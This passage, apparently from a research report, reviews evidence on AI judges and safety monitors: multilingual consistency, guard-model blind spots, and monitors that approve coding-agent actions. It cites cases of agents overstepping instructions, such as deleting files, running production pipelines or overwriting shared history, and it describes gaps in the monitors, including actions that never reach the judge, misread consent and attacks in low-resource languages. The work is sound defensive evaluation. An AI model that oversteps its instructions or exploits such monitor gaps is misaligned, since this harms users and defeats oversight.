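These kappas make some judges look less consistent than they were. Every answer in the study was correct, so a good judge should nearly always say "correct", and kappa can be low in that case even when few verdicts differ. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the reading comprehension answers and had a kappa of 0.14. Together, these figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o's best kappa, 0.54 on summaries, corresponds to only 79% agreement. Kappa also made judges look less consistent in *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how models present political information. Three judges were unanimous on 93% of the verdicts about impartiality, but their kappa was 0.29 because 97%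 of the verdicts were passes.

Other inconsistencies were real. Llama 3.3 70B accepted only 54% of the correct translations, and its verdicts in two languages matched about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Fu and Liu found that neither larger size nor multilingual training directly made judges more consistent. Versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters showed no steady trend, and the 14-billion version beat the largest one on translations. The evidence about training is weaker because Aya-Expanse, the model built for many languages, also differs from the others in size and design.

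As a remedy, the researchers took the majority vote of three open-weight models. On yes-or-no verdicts, the vote was more consistent than the worst of the three in four of the five tasks, raising kappa by 0.12 to 0.25. That comparison is relevant only to a company that might pick the worst model by accident. The vote needed three times as many model runs as Qwen 2.5 72B alone, but its average kappa was only slightly higher (0.29 compared with 0.27). On grades, Qwen alone did slightly better than the vote.

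Those models are now old. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested newer ones on exam questions in 23 languages. It paired each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, which avoids the problem with kappa. One of the judges, Jev, is a low-cost model that outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. The paper also compared the judges with people at spotting hallucinations, claims in a summary that the original article does not support. The accuracy figures below weight the two possible correct verdicts equally.

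| Judge | Kappa across 23 languages | Same verdict as in English | Accuracy on exam answers | Accuracy on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.95 | 97.8% | 96.1% | 79.2% |
| Jev | 0.81 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 85.7% | 82.9% | 84.9% |

GPT-6.1 was by far the most consistent judge, but it agreed least with people about hallucinations. Its consistency on the exam questions probably comes from knowing the answers, which doesn't help much in deciding whether a message is harassment.

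In low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts changed from right in English to wrong, and only 1.4% changed from wrong to right. Most of the new errors were wrong answers that Jev had rejected in English but now accepted. Half of the answers were wrong, so this happened with about one in six wrong answers. Qwen mostly made the opposite error, rejecting right answers. Results varied widely among low-resource languages, with Jev giving the same verdict as in English 97% of the time in Albanian and 78% in Yoruba.

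Small judges do worse on such tasks. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of questions, again with equal chances of a right or wrong answer. Its accuracy ranged from 49% to 74%, where guessing would give 50%, and its kappa across languages ranged from 0.20 to 0.55. The kappas are hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 was 95% accurate on one set but had a kappa of only 0.29, whereas a judge that accurate in every language would have a kappa of at least 0.78. Either the accuracy figures leave out some languages or the researchers calculated kappa on something other than the verdicts.

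Size also matters for judges that monitor agents. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, but kept the agent's proposed action and the correct label the same. Among 19 judges, only some with fewer than 10 billion parameters caught significantly fewer attacks after translation. The detection rate of the worst affected, Nemotron Nano 9B, fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the language. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions instead.

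The strongest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts whatever the language of the request, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers hid the request. Among the other judges, a few long requests caused most of the changes in verdict. After one request, a fine-tuned judge blocked 12% of the agent's actions when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. The test used only 58 different requests, so the averages could be quite different on another set.

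The language of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on Korean support conversations. Writing the rules in Korean instead of English changed 11% to 16% of verdicts. Restating a Korean rule in another form, for example as a negative, changed 24% of GPT-5.4 Nano's verdicts but only 4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. As with reworded policies, accuracy may stay the same even when verdicts change. Jev was about equally accurate on exam answers with English and translated instructions.

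### Agreement with native speakers

Many researchers use judges in several languages without checking them in each one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers. In 23, researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human judgments or an answer key in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. In eight, they did not check the judge at all, and three of those eight used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

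In a 2024 study listed in the review's table of results, Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of native speakers of ten Indian languages. The average kappa was 0.49 when GPT-4 chose between two answers and 0.31 when it scored answers one at a time. Agreement was especially low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi for the choices, and in Bengali and Odia for the scores.

More recent results for safety are better. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a judge and native speakers agreed on whether replies were safe with a kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. Models have improved since 2024, but judging whether a reply is safe is also easier than judging how good it is, and the annotators followed the same scoring rules as the judge. In *IndicSafe* (2026), where GPT-4o chose among four labels, the average kappa across languages was 0.63.

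Newer models also disagree with people on harder material. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with human annotators on 500 replies to jailbreaks from five countries, including Japan, South Korea and Spain, and found a kappa of 0.65. Two other judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, had a kappa of 0.84 with each other but matched the human verdicts only 80% and 84% of the time. As in English, agreement between judges therefore cannot replace native speakers' labels.

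Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested judges in eight languages. They asked chatbots to write articles about false claims, and native speakers marked whether each chatbot complied or refused. As judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the native speakers about 90% of the time overall. Agreement in individual languages was usually above 85%, but it was notably lower in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

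Even 85% is less impressive than it sounds. In Nepali, Llama complied with more than 97% of requests about every region, so a judge that always answered "complied" would have been over 97% accurate on those replies. Recognising a refusal is also one of a judge's easiest tasks. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agreed with one another fairly well about refusals to violent requests but particularly poorly about cultural sensitivity.

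Some judges have trouble telling whether a text is in good language. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The rank correlation between the two was 0.46 for grammar but only 0.16 for whether the text was correct Bashkir, and the lower figure could be due to chance. On correct Bashkir, the judges ranked GPT-2, a very weak model, above the far newer YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers did the opposite.

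Running the judge again and checking for consistency would not reveal such problems. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-written stories for five African communities. In Hausa, the passages it marked in different runs overlapped well, with an F1 of 0.82. Its F1 against the passages people had marked was 0.08 for exact matches and 0.20 with partial matches counted. People also agreed with one another less than the judge agreed with itself, so the task was partly subjective.

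### The joint government tests

The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports one of the broadest comparisons. Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages with prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The testers weighed cost against performance to choose a third model, which judged whether each reply was acceptable. People then reviewed its verdicts in every language.

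| Language | Verdicts on which judge and people differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

The most common cause was a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The chatbot mentioned legal issues but explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it. Apologies have a similar effect on judges in English. A company could check for this problem by testing its judge on harmful replies that start with a disclaimer.

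The disagreement rates may understate how much harm the judge missed. Averaged over all languages, people rejected about 15% of one chatbot's replies and 26% of the other's. A judge that differed from people on 18.9% of verdicts could therefore have missed most of the harmful replies, although the 18.9% also includes false alarms.

The ranking of languages is less reliable. Japanese has far more training text than Kiswahili but had a much higher rate of disagreement. Different institutes reviewed different languages, usually with few annotators, and some may have been stricter than others. The Cantonese test also left out the jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

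Agents seem harder to judge. According to the UK AI Security Institute, judges in a joint test of agents differed from people on about 23% of verdicts for one model and 28% for another. In most languages, the judges were more lenient.

### Small guard models by language

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three small guard models in 11 languages on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful sentences expressed hatred without slurs or swearing, and the harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to criticise it. The table shows the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate.

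| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15% / 41% | 9% / 26% | 1% / 61% |
| Mandarin | 28% / 40% | 24% / 23% | 6% / 61% |
| Polish | 42% / 44% | 19% / 31% | 3% / 64% |
| Arabic | 50% / 43% | 63% / 29% | 16% / 69% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 72% / 23% | 77% / 20% | 40% / 57% |

The larger Qwen3Guard did better than the small version in nine languages but missed more hate in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it online. Its AUROC was only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, barely above chance, so its threshold is not the main cause. In the other nine languages, average AUROC rose from 0.65 with the small version to 0.81 with the large one. A company that switched to the large version would improve its average but widen the gap between languages.

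PolyGuard's training data included both languages, and native speakers could tell the two kinds of sentence apart with 86% accuracy in Arabic and 92% in Hindi. The guard models performed worst in Hindi but also raised fewer false alarms there than in any other language, so a report that covered only false alarms would make Hindi look like their best language.

These error rates do not apply to ordinary traffic, because the harmless sentences were deliberately difficult and the guard models were built to check requests to chatbots. The hateful sentences in each language came from only about 20 templates. The researchers work for or advise a company that sells a different approach to detecting harm. But they used public test sentences and models, and the differences between languages are too large to be due to chance.

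Coverage can also be poor in other languages. Khan and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 8B the same requests for misinformation in several languages. It flagged 43% of them in English, 50% in Urdu and 9% in Igbo. The researchers count every request as unsafe, although many do not fit any category in the guard model's policy. The test had no harmless requests, so the higher figure for Urdu may only mean that the model flags more requests of every kind in that language.

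Results also depend heavily on the test set. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that the F1 of Qwen3Guard 8B, in its looser setting, fell from 0.84 on one multilingual set of prompts to 0.52 on another. Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.45, and it caught only 29% of the harmful prompts in the second set. A developer's claim that a guard model supports a language is therefore weak evidence of how much harm it will catch in that language.

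Training on the target languages seems to help guard models, even though Fu and Liu saw no benefit for general-purpose judges. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter guard model trained on safety examples in nine languages scored 31% higher on multilingual tests than its developers' earlier English model. *IndicGuard* (2026), which covers English and ten Indian languages, reports an average F1 of 0.88 and a gap of only about 0.01 between English and the other languages. Both results come from the developers' own evaluations, and the models may do worse on local slang or unfamiliar kinds of harm.

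Regional language may need its own model. For *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a small classifier for Singapore on top of an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers. It supports English, Chinese and Malay, and partly supports Tamil. It outperformed several commercial and open systems on 17 benchmarks, including public English ones. The Singapore government now uses it. The researchers credit good local data for its performance and did not have to fine-tune a large model.

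Sabadin and colleagues note that test sets rarely include messages that switch between languages, so nobody knows how often guard models miss harm in them. In the joint government tests, chatbots mixed languages in their replies in every language except English and French, and the judge had trouble recognising attacks that used several languages.

### How an average hides a blind spot

Suppose a company receives 10,000 harmful messages, 95% of them in languages its judge handles well and 5% in one it handles badly. The judge misses 5% of the first group and 60% of the second:

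0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%

The judge misses 300 of the 500 harmful messages in the second group, which is 39% of its 775 misses, even though its overall miss rate looks acceptable. If the company lowered the miss rate only in the main languages, from 5% to 4%, the overall rate would fall to 6.8% with no benefit to the people the judge protects least.

Collecting test messages separately for each language is a much more efficient way to find such a blind spot than drawing a random sample. Measuring a 60% miss rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 90 harmful messages in that language, and a random sample would need about 1,800 harmful messages to include that many.

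Small samples can also show gaps between languages where none exist. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a judge has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the company tests 100 items per language, the best and worst results will differ by about 9 percentage points on average through chance alone. A company needs about 200 items per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the others, and about 800 if the difference is 5 points. These numbers apply separately to harmful and harmless items.

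### Translating before judging

A company could also translate every message into English and use an English judge. None of these studies tests that approach directly, but comparisons of the same text in different languages show how much a perfect translation could help.

The benefit of translating into English depends on the language. Giving Llama Guard 3 the English versions of the Igbo requests in Khan and colleagues' test would have raised the share it flagged from 9% to 43%. For the Urdu requests, it would have lowered the share from 50% to 43%. Judging the English versions of exam answers would have raised Jev's accuracy by about 9 percentage points in low-resource languages, but GPT-6.1 had little to gain because its verdicts rarely changed.

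Translations contain errors, especially when a small judge does the translating itself. Fu and Lu had Qwen2.5-7B translate each item into several languages, judge every version and take the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by about one percentage point on four sets of questions, but on two others it lowered accuracy from 59% to 49% and from 67% to 50%. In the last set, the judge must decide what a pronoun such as "it" refers to. In many languages the choice of pronoun depends on the noun it refers to, so a wrong choice in translation may have misled the judge.

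When Fu and Lu showed the model its conflicting verdicts and reasons from the different languages and had it reconsider, accuracy on the pronoun questions rose to 73%, compared with 69% when it reconsidered in one language. The method can take three rounds with several versions of each item, so it is too slow and expensive for most live filters.

Translation can also remove the details that make a message harmful. Machine translations of the test prompts into Cantonese kept mixing in Mandarin, so translators had to correct them heavily. Slang, insults and Hindi in Latin letters are likely to cause similar problems. A judge may not need explanations of local expressions, since Alloula and colleagues found that explaining regional terms in four languages brought no consistent improvement.

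A company can compare the two approaches by having native speakers label messages in each language as harmful or harmless, then running the judge on the originals and on machine translations. If the judge catches some harmful messages only in the original and others only in translation, the company could judge both versions and flag a message when either verdict is "unsafe". This would reduce misses but raise more false alarms, and every message would need a translation and a second verdict.

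## Tests of whole pipelines and systems in use

How well a pipeline works depends on its judge's error rates, but also on which items reach the judge, what information the judge receives and what happens after it flags something. Much of the evidence about complete systems comes from programming agents, because their developers now let judge models approve actions that people used to approve.

### Sixteen monitors and planted failures

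In July 2026, Apollo Research compared 16 models as monitors of programming agents. The company took real coding sessions, some its own and some from the public collection SWE-chat, and had a model edit a failure into each. The failures were of five kinds: exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of other safety and security problems. A filter removed sessions that no longer looked realistic, which left 2,904.

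Each judge read a whole session and scored it from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). The judge was told which kind of failure to look for, but not where it was or how severe the editing model had tried to make it. The models that produced the reference scores had both pieces of information.

A company using a monitor in practice would not know which kind of failure to expect, so covering all five kinds with these instructions might take five checks per session, at up to five times the cost. The comparison also gives no miss rates, because the researchers did not turn the scores into verdicts.

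The small judges made very different errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not flag the failures. GPT-5.4 Mini identified them but gave them low scores because of their context. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tended to score how well the agent had done its task instead of how much harm it had caused.

GPT-5.4 Nano exaggerated risks. In one session, an agent saved a website token that any visitor to the site could see. The reference score was 2, but Nano gave the session an 8 and described a worst-case leak. When Shekkizhar and colleagues used Nano to judge conversations, it was too lenient, so a company can't assume that a model will err in the same direction on every task.

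The kind of error determines whether a company can correct it. Lowering the score that triggers a review might fix many of Mini's errors, since Mini had detected the failures, but it would help much less with Haiku's.

Large judges had weaknesses too. In another session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. The reference score was 8, but Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest overall rank correlation with the reference (0.90), gave the session a 5. A company that reviewed only sessions with a score of 7 or more would have missed this one.

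Reasoning before the verdict helped the small judges most. It raised the rank correlations of Haiku, Flash-Lite and Mini, which were 0.67 to 0.72 without reasoning, by 0.06 to 0.09. They were still well below the 0.89 that Claude Sonnet 5 reached without reasoning. Opus 4.8 gained only 0.012. Apollo Research suggests that the required output format, a detailed explanation with a fixed structure, already provided most of the benefit of reasoning. Longer explanations were no more accurate than shorter ones.

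### Panels and their cost

Averaging the scores of two different models nearly always worked better than running one model twice. Repeated calls don't correct a judge's tendency to score too high or too low, but models from different companies often have opposite tendencies, which partly cancel. Models from the same company made more similar errors, with correlations as high as 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

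Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found little benefit in mixing models from different companies when strong models chose the better of two replies. The difference in tasks may explain this. A severity score reflects how harsh the judge is, which averaging can correct for, but harshness has less effect on a choice between two replies.

Apollo Research recommends these judges and panels, depending on the budget:

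| Judge or panel | Cost per session |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without reasoning | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.89 |

The researchers advise against using Nano alone, but adding it to Gemini 3 Flash costs less than half a cent per session. They found that two cheap models together often beat one expensive model. Combining models has only a small benefit at the top of the price range, where the most expensive panel had a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for Opus alone at less than half the price.

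Even that gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the best panels using the same sessions on which they reported results. The reference scores also came from several models working together, so a mixed panel may agree with them partly because it resembles the process that produced them. Apollo Research has a commercial interest in the subject because, according to its *AI Agent Monitoring*, it is developing its own monitoring product, Watcher.

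### A cheap first check in Claude Code

The fastest strong judge in that comparison typically took about 20 seconds per session, which is acceptable for reviewing finished work, but auto mode in Claude Code has to decide before the agent acts.

The agent can usually read files and edit those in the project folder without being checked by the judge, and users can add rules that allow other specific actions. The judge checks most other actions, including web requests and shell commands (text instructions to the operating system).

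The judge has two stages, which use the same model and the same material. The first stage writes a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. The second reasons carefully about whatever the first flags. The system can reuse most of the first stage's processing of the prompt, so the second stage needs less computation.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Otherwise, an agent could argue for a dangerous action, or instructions on a hostile web page could reach the judge. When Anthropic included this material, the judge also did worse on real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions.

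| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As in other cascades that pass on only flagged items, the second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. Judging by these figures, it released about 95% of the false alarms, 4% of the flagged data leaks and 11% of the flagged cases of overstepping. That would be a good tradeoff for most companies, since a filter that blocks one harmless action in twelve would be hard to work with.

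In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The developers tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every solution they found did more harm than good.

Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise estimate. A miss rate of 17% means nine missed cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs.

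These results support using a low-compute first check, but they do not show that a small model could do it. Both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, and Anthropic's documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. The first stage uses little compute because it produces so little text, and a small model in its place might miss more.

OpenAI's similar system for its Codex agent uses GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approves about 99% of the actions it reviews and catches 90.3% of artificial cases of overstepping. More powerful models were better at detecting risks and working out what the user wanted. That is a reason to be cautious about using a smaller model, because misjudged consent caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

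### Harm that a command does not reveal

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 128 requests that left the target, scale or risk of a task unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked. More than a third of all actions never reached the judge, because the agents made changes by editing project files. On the 160 actions that did reach it, the judge had a miss rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 32%.

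Ji and colleagues point out that their results do not contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, because they used deliberately ambiguous requests. But the results show how much a pipeline's miss rate can depend on actions that its judge never checks.

Judges can also lack the information they need. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested automatic approvers on 682 programming tasks in which an ordinary-looking request could lead to damage. Without an approver, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With each of the five approvers that decided from text alone, 14.8% to 18.8% did.

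One of the five was Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, at 16.0%. Auto mode was slightly better, at 14.8%, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also used an OpenAI model as auto mode's judge and ran auto mode in different software from the guard models. Neither approver came close to preventing most of the harm.

The researchers also built 102 dangerous tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool the user asked the agent to run. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing in either group. Even a perfect judge could not tell the twins apart if it saw only the request and command.

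The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the judge a short report of the effects. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the environment to its earlier state. With Caper, 8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 72% without an approver, and Caper blocked 1% of the harmless twins. Without the report, the same judge blocked 62% of the twins.

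The report was less useful to a weaker judge. It reduced that judge's wrongful blocks from 54% to 5%, but the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 25% to 33%. With only 102 tasks, that increase could be due to chance. A company that uses a small judge may therefore need to give it better information and check that it uses that information correctly.

Better information also helped auto mode. Anthropic describes a two-week trial in which Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in real coding sessions. The developers then gave the judge more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks the developers had seen and a separate set they had not.

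In another of the company's tests, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude agents through hostile content succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode, so nearly all of the protection came from the agents themselves. The test therefore provides little evidence about the judge.

### Which people to compare a judge with

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, partly because of the study of 1,053 paid testers described earlier. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands that the testers saw. People blocked 143 of them and auto mode blocked 937. The reported overlaps give the full breakdown:

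| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Using these testers as an extra check on auto mode would have caught only six more commands. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own code, so they may have taken less care than usual. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so auto mode's 89% catch rate does not apply to subtle overstepping.

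The comparison counts only misses. A judge that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison would also measure how often people and auto mode refused harmless requests.

The company also has an interest in the result, because fewer interruptions make its product more useful. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about hijacking.

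*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use programming agents, also supports the finding that people approve actions too readily. About 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help, since developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not.

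People may also lack the information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents damaging files. Problems with human approval contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effects clear. Judge models, like human reviewers, can have trouble telling what a command will do, so a report of its effects might help both.

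The right human baseline depends on whom the judge will replace. A company whose users approve nearly everything should compare the judge with those users, and by that standard auto mode is a clear improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for people who check every action carefully.

For a live database or other system where one mistake could do serious damage, the judge should have to match an attentive engineer. The default study did not include that comparison. Beating the testers is a low standard, since a judge could do so while blocking only a fifth of dangerous commands.

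### A tiered filter for chatbot requests

In chatbots, the corresponding trade-off is between giving harmful answers and refusing harmless requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested filters for a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. The judge was Jev, the low-cost model that outputs probabilities.

The simplest filter blocked a prompt if Jev gave it at least a 50% probability of being harmful. The tiered version sent prompts below 30% straight to the chatbot and blocked those at 90% or above. For those in between, the chatbot wrote a reply and Jev judged it. The tiered version needed this second check for 79 of the 970 prompts (8.1%).

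| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Replies reviewed, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Single threshold, 50% | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tiered, 30% and 90% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Single threshold, retuned | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Tiered, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The tiered filter answered 23 more harmful prompts than the original single-threshold filter and refused 17 fewer harmless ones. But the researchers got a better result by raising the single threshold to 76.5%, with no second check. That filter refused as few harmless prompts as the original tiered filter and answered fewer harmful ones.

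Retuning the tiered filter too gave it a slight lead, but the lead disappeared on new data. When the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, both designs answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones. The best tiered filter no longer sent any replies for review.

The second check contributed little because Jev blocked replies to harmful prompts (7 of the 36 reviewed, or 19%) only slightly more often than replies to harmless ones (6 of 43, or 14%). This may be because it received the reply without the user's question. In auto mode, by contrast, the second stage uses the same model as the first but reasons at length, and it removes most of the false alarms. A company should test whether a second stage improves on the first before paying for it.

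The 8.1% figure would not apply to ordinary traffic either. The filter reviewed replies to 17% of the harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones, so the overall share depends on the mix of prompts. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and are designed to look dangerous, such as one that asks how to choke an opponent in judo. Everyday messages would probably cause fewer reviews and refusals.

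The harmful prompts also varied in difficulty. Most came from the AdvBench collection, and the original tiered filter let the chatbot answer only 0.6% of those, compared with 18.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts. The overall figure of 5.6% therefore depends heavily on the large share of easy prompts.

The researchers counted every reply to a harmful prompt that was not a refusal, but not all of these replies were harmful. One researcher read 40 of them from the unfiltered chatbot and found harmful content in 34. The table is therefore better for comparing filters than for estimating how much harm would reach users.

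### Harm that nobody flagged

Companies that run judges on real traffic rarely know how much harm the judges miss. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions raised alerts of moderate severity, many because of deliberate tests, and none raised an alert of the highest severity. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels.

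Employees can report only what they notice, so that last result does not establish a miss rate of zero. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain harm, obvious in 200 and subtle in 800. A monitor flags all of the obvious cases and a quarter of the subtle ones. If employees report 50 cases, all obvious, the monitor has caught everything they reported but missed 600 harmful sessions.

The 52 real cases behind auto mode's 17% miss rate have the same limitation. They came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later. The judge's miss rate on harm that nobody noticed could be much higher.

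Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison leaves out sessions that the safety systems failed to flag. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions those systems flagged by mistake. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there, even if such harm was equally common across modes. Users may also have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

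A count of the judge's misses also leaves out any harm caused by actions that skip the judge. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions needed no review because they stayed inside Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage they can do.

The most direct way to measure how much harm a judge misses is to have people carefully read a random sample of the sessions it passed. This takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 such sessions and found nothing, the true rate of harmful sessions could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. Among 10 million sessions, that would mean 10,000 harmful ones, ten times the number of moderate alerts that OpenAI's monitor raised.

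A company can plant known failures in live traffic, as Apollo Research did with recorded sessions. This costs much less and gives a separate miss rate for each kind of failure. But the company can plant only the kinds of failure it has thought of, and artificial cases may be easier to catch than real ones. To find other kinds of harm, it still depends on incident reports, user complaints and people who read sessions that raised no alert.
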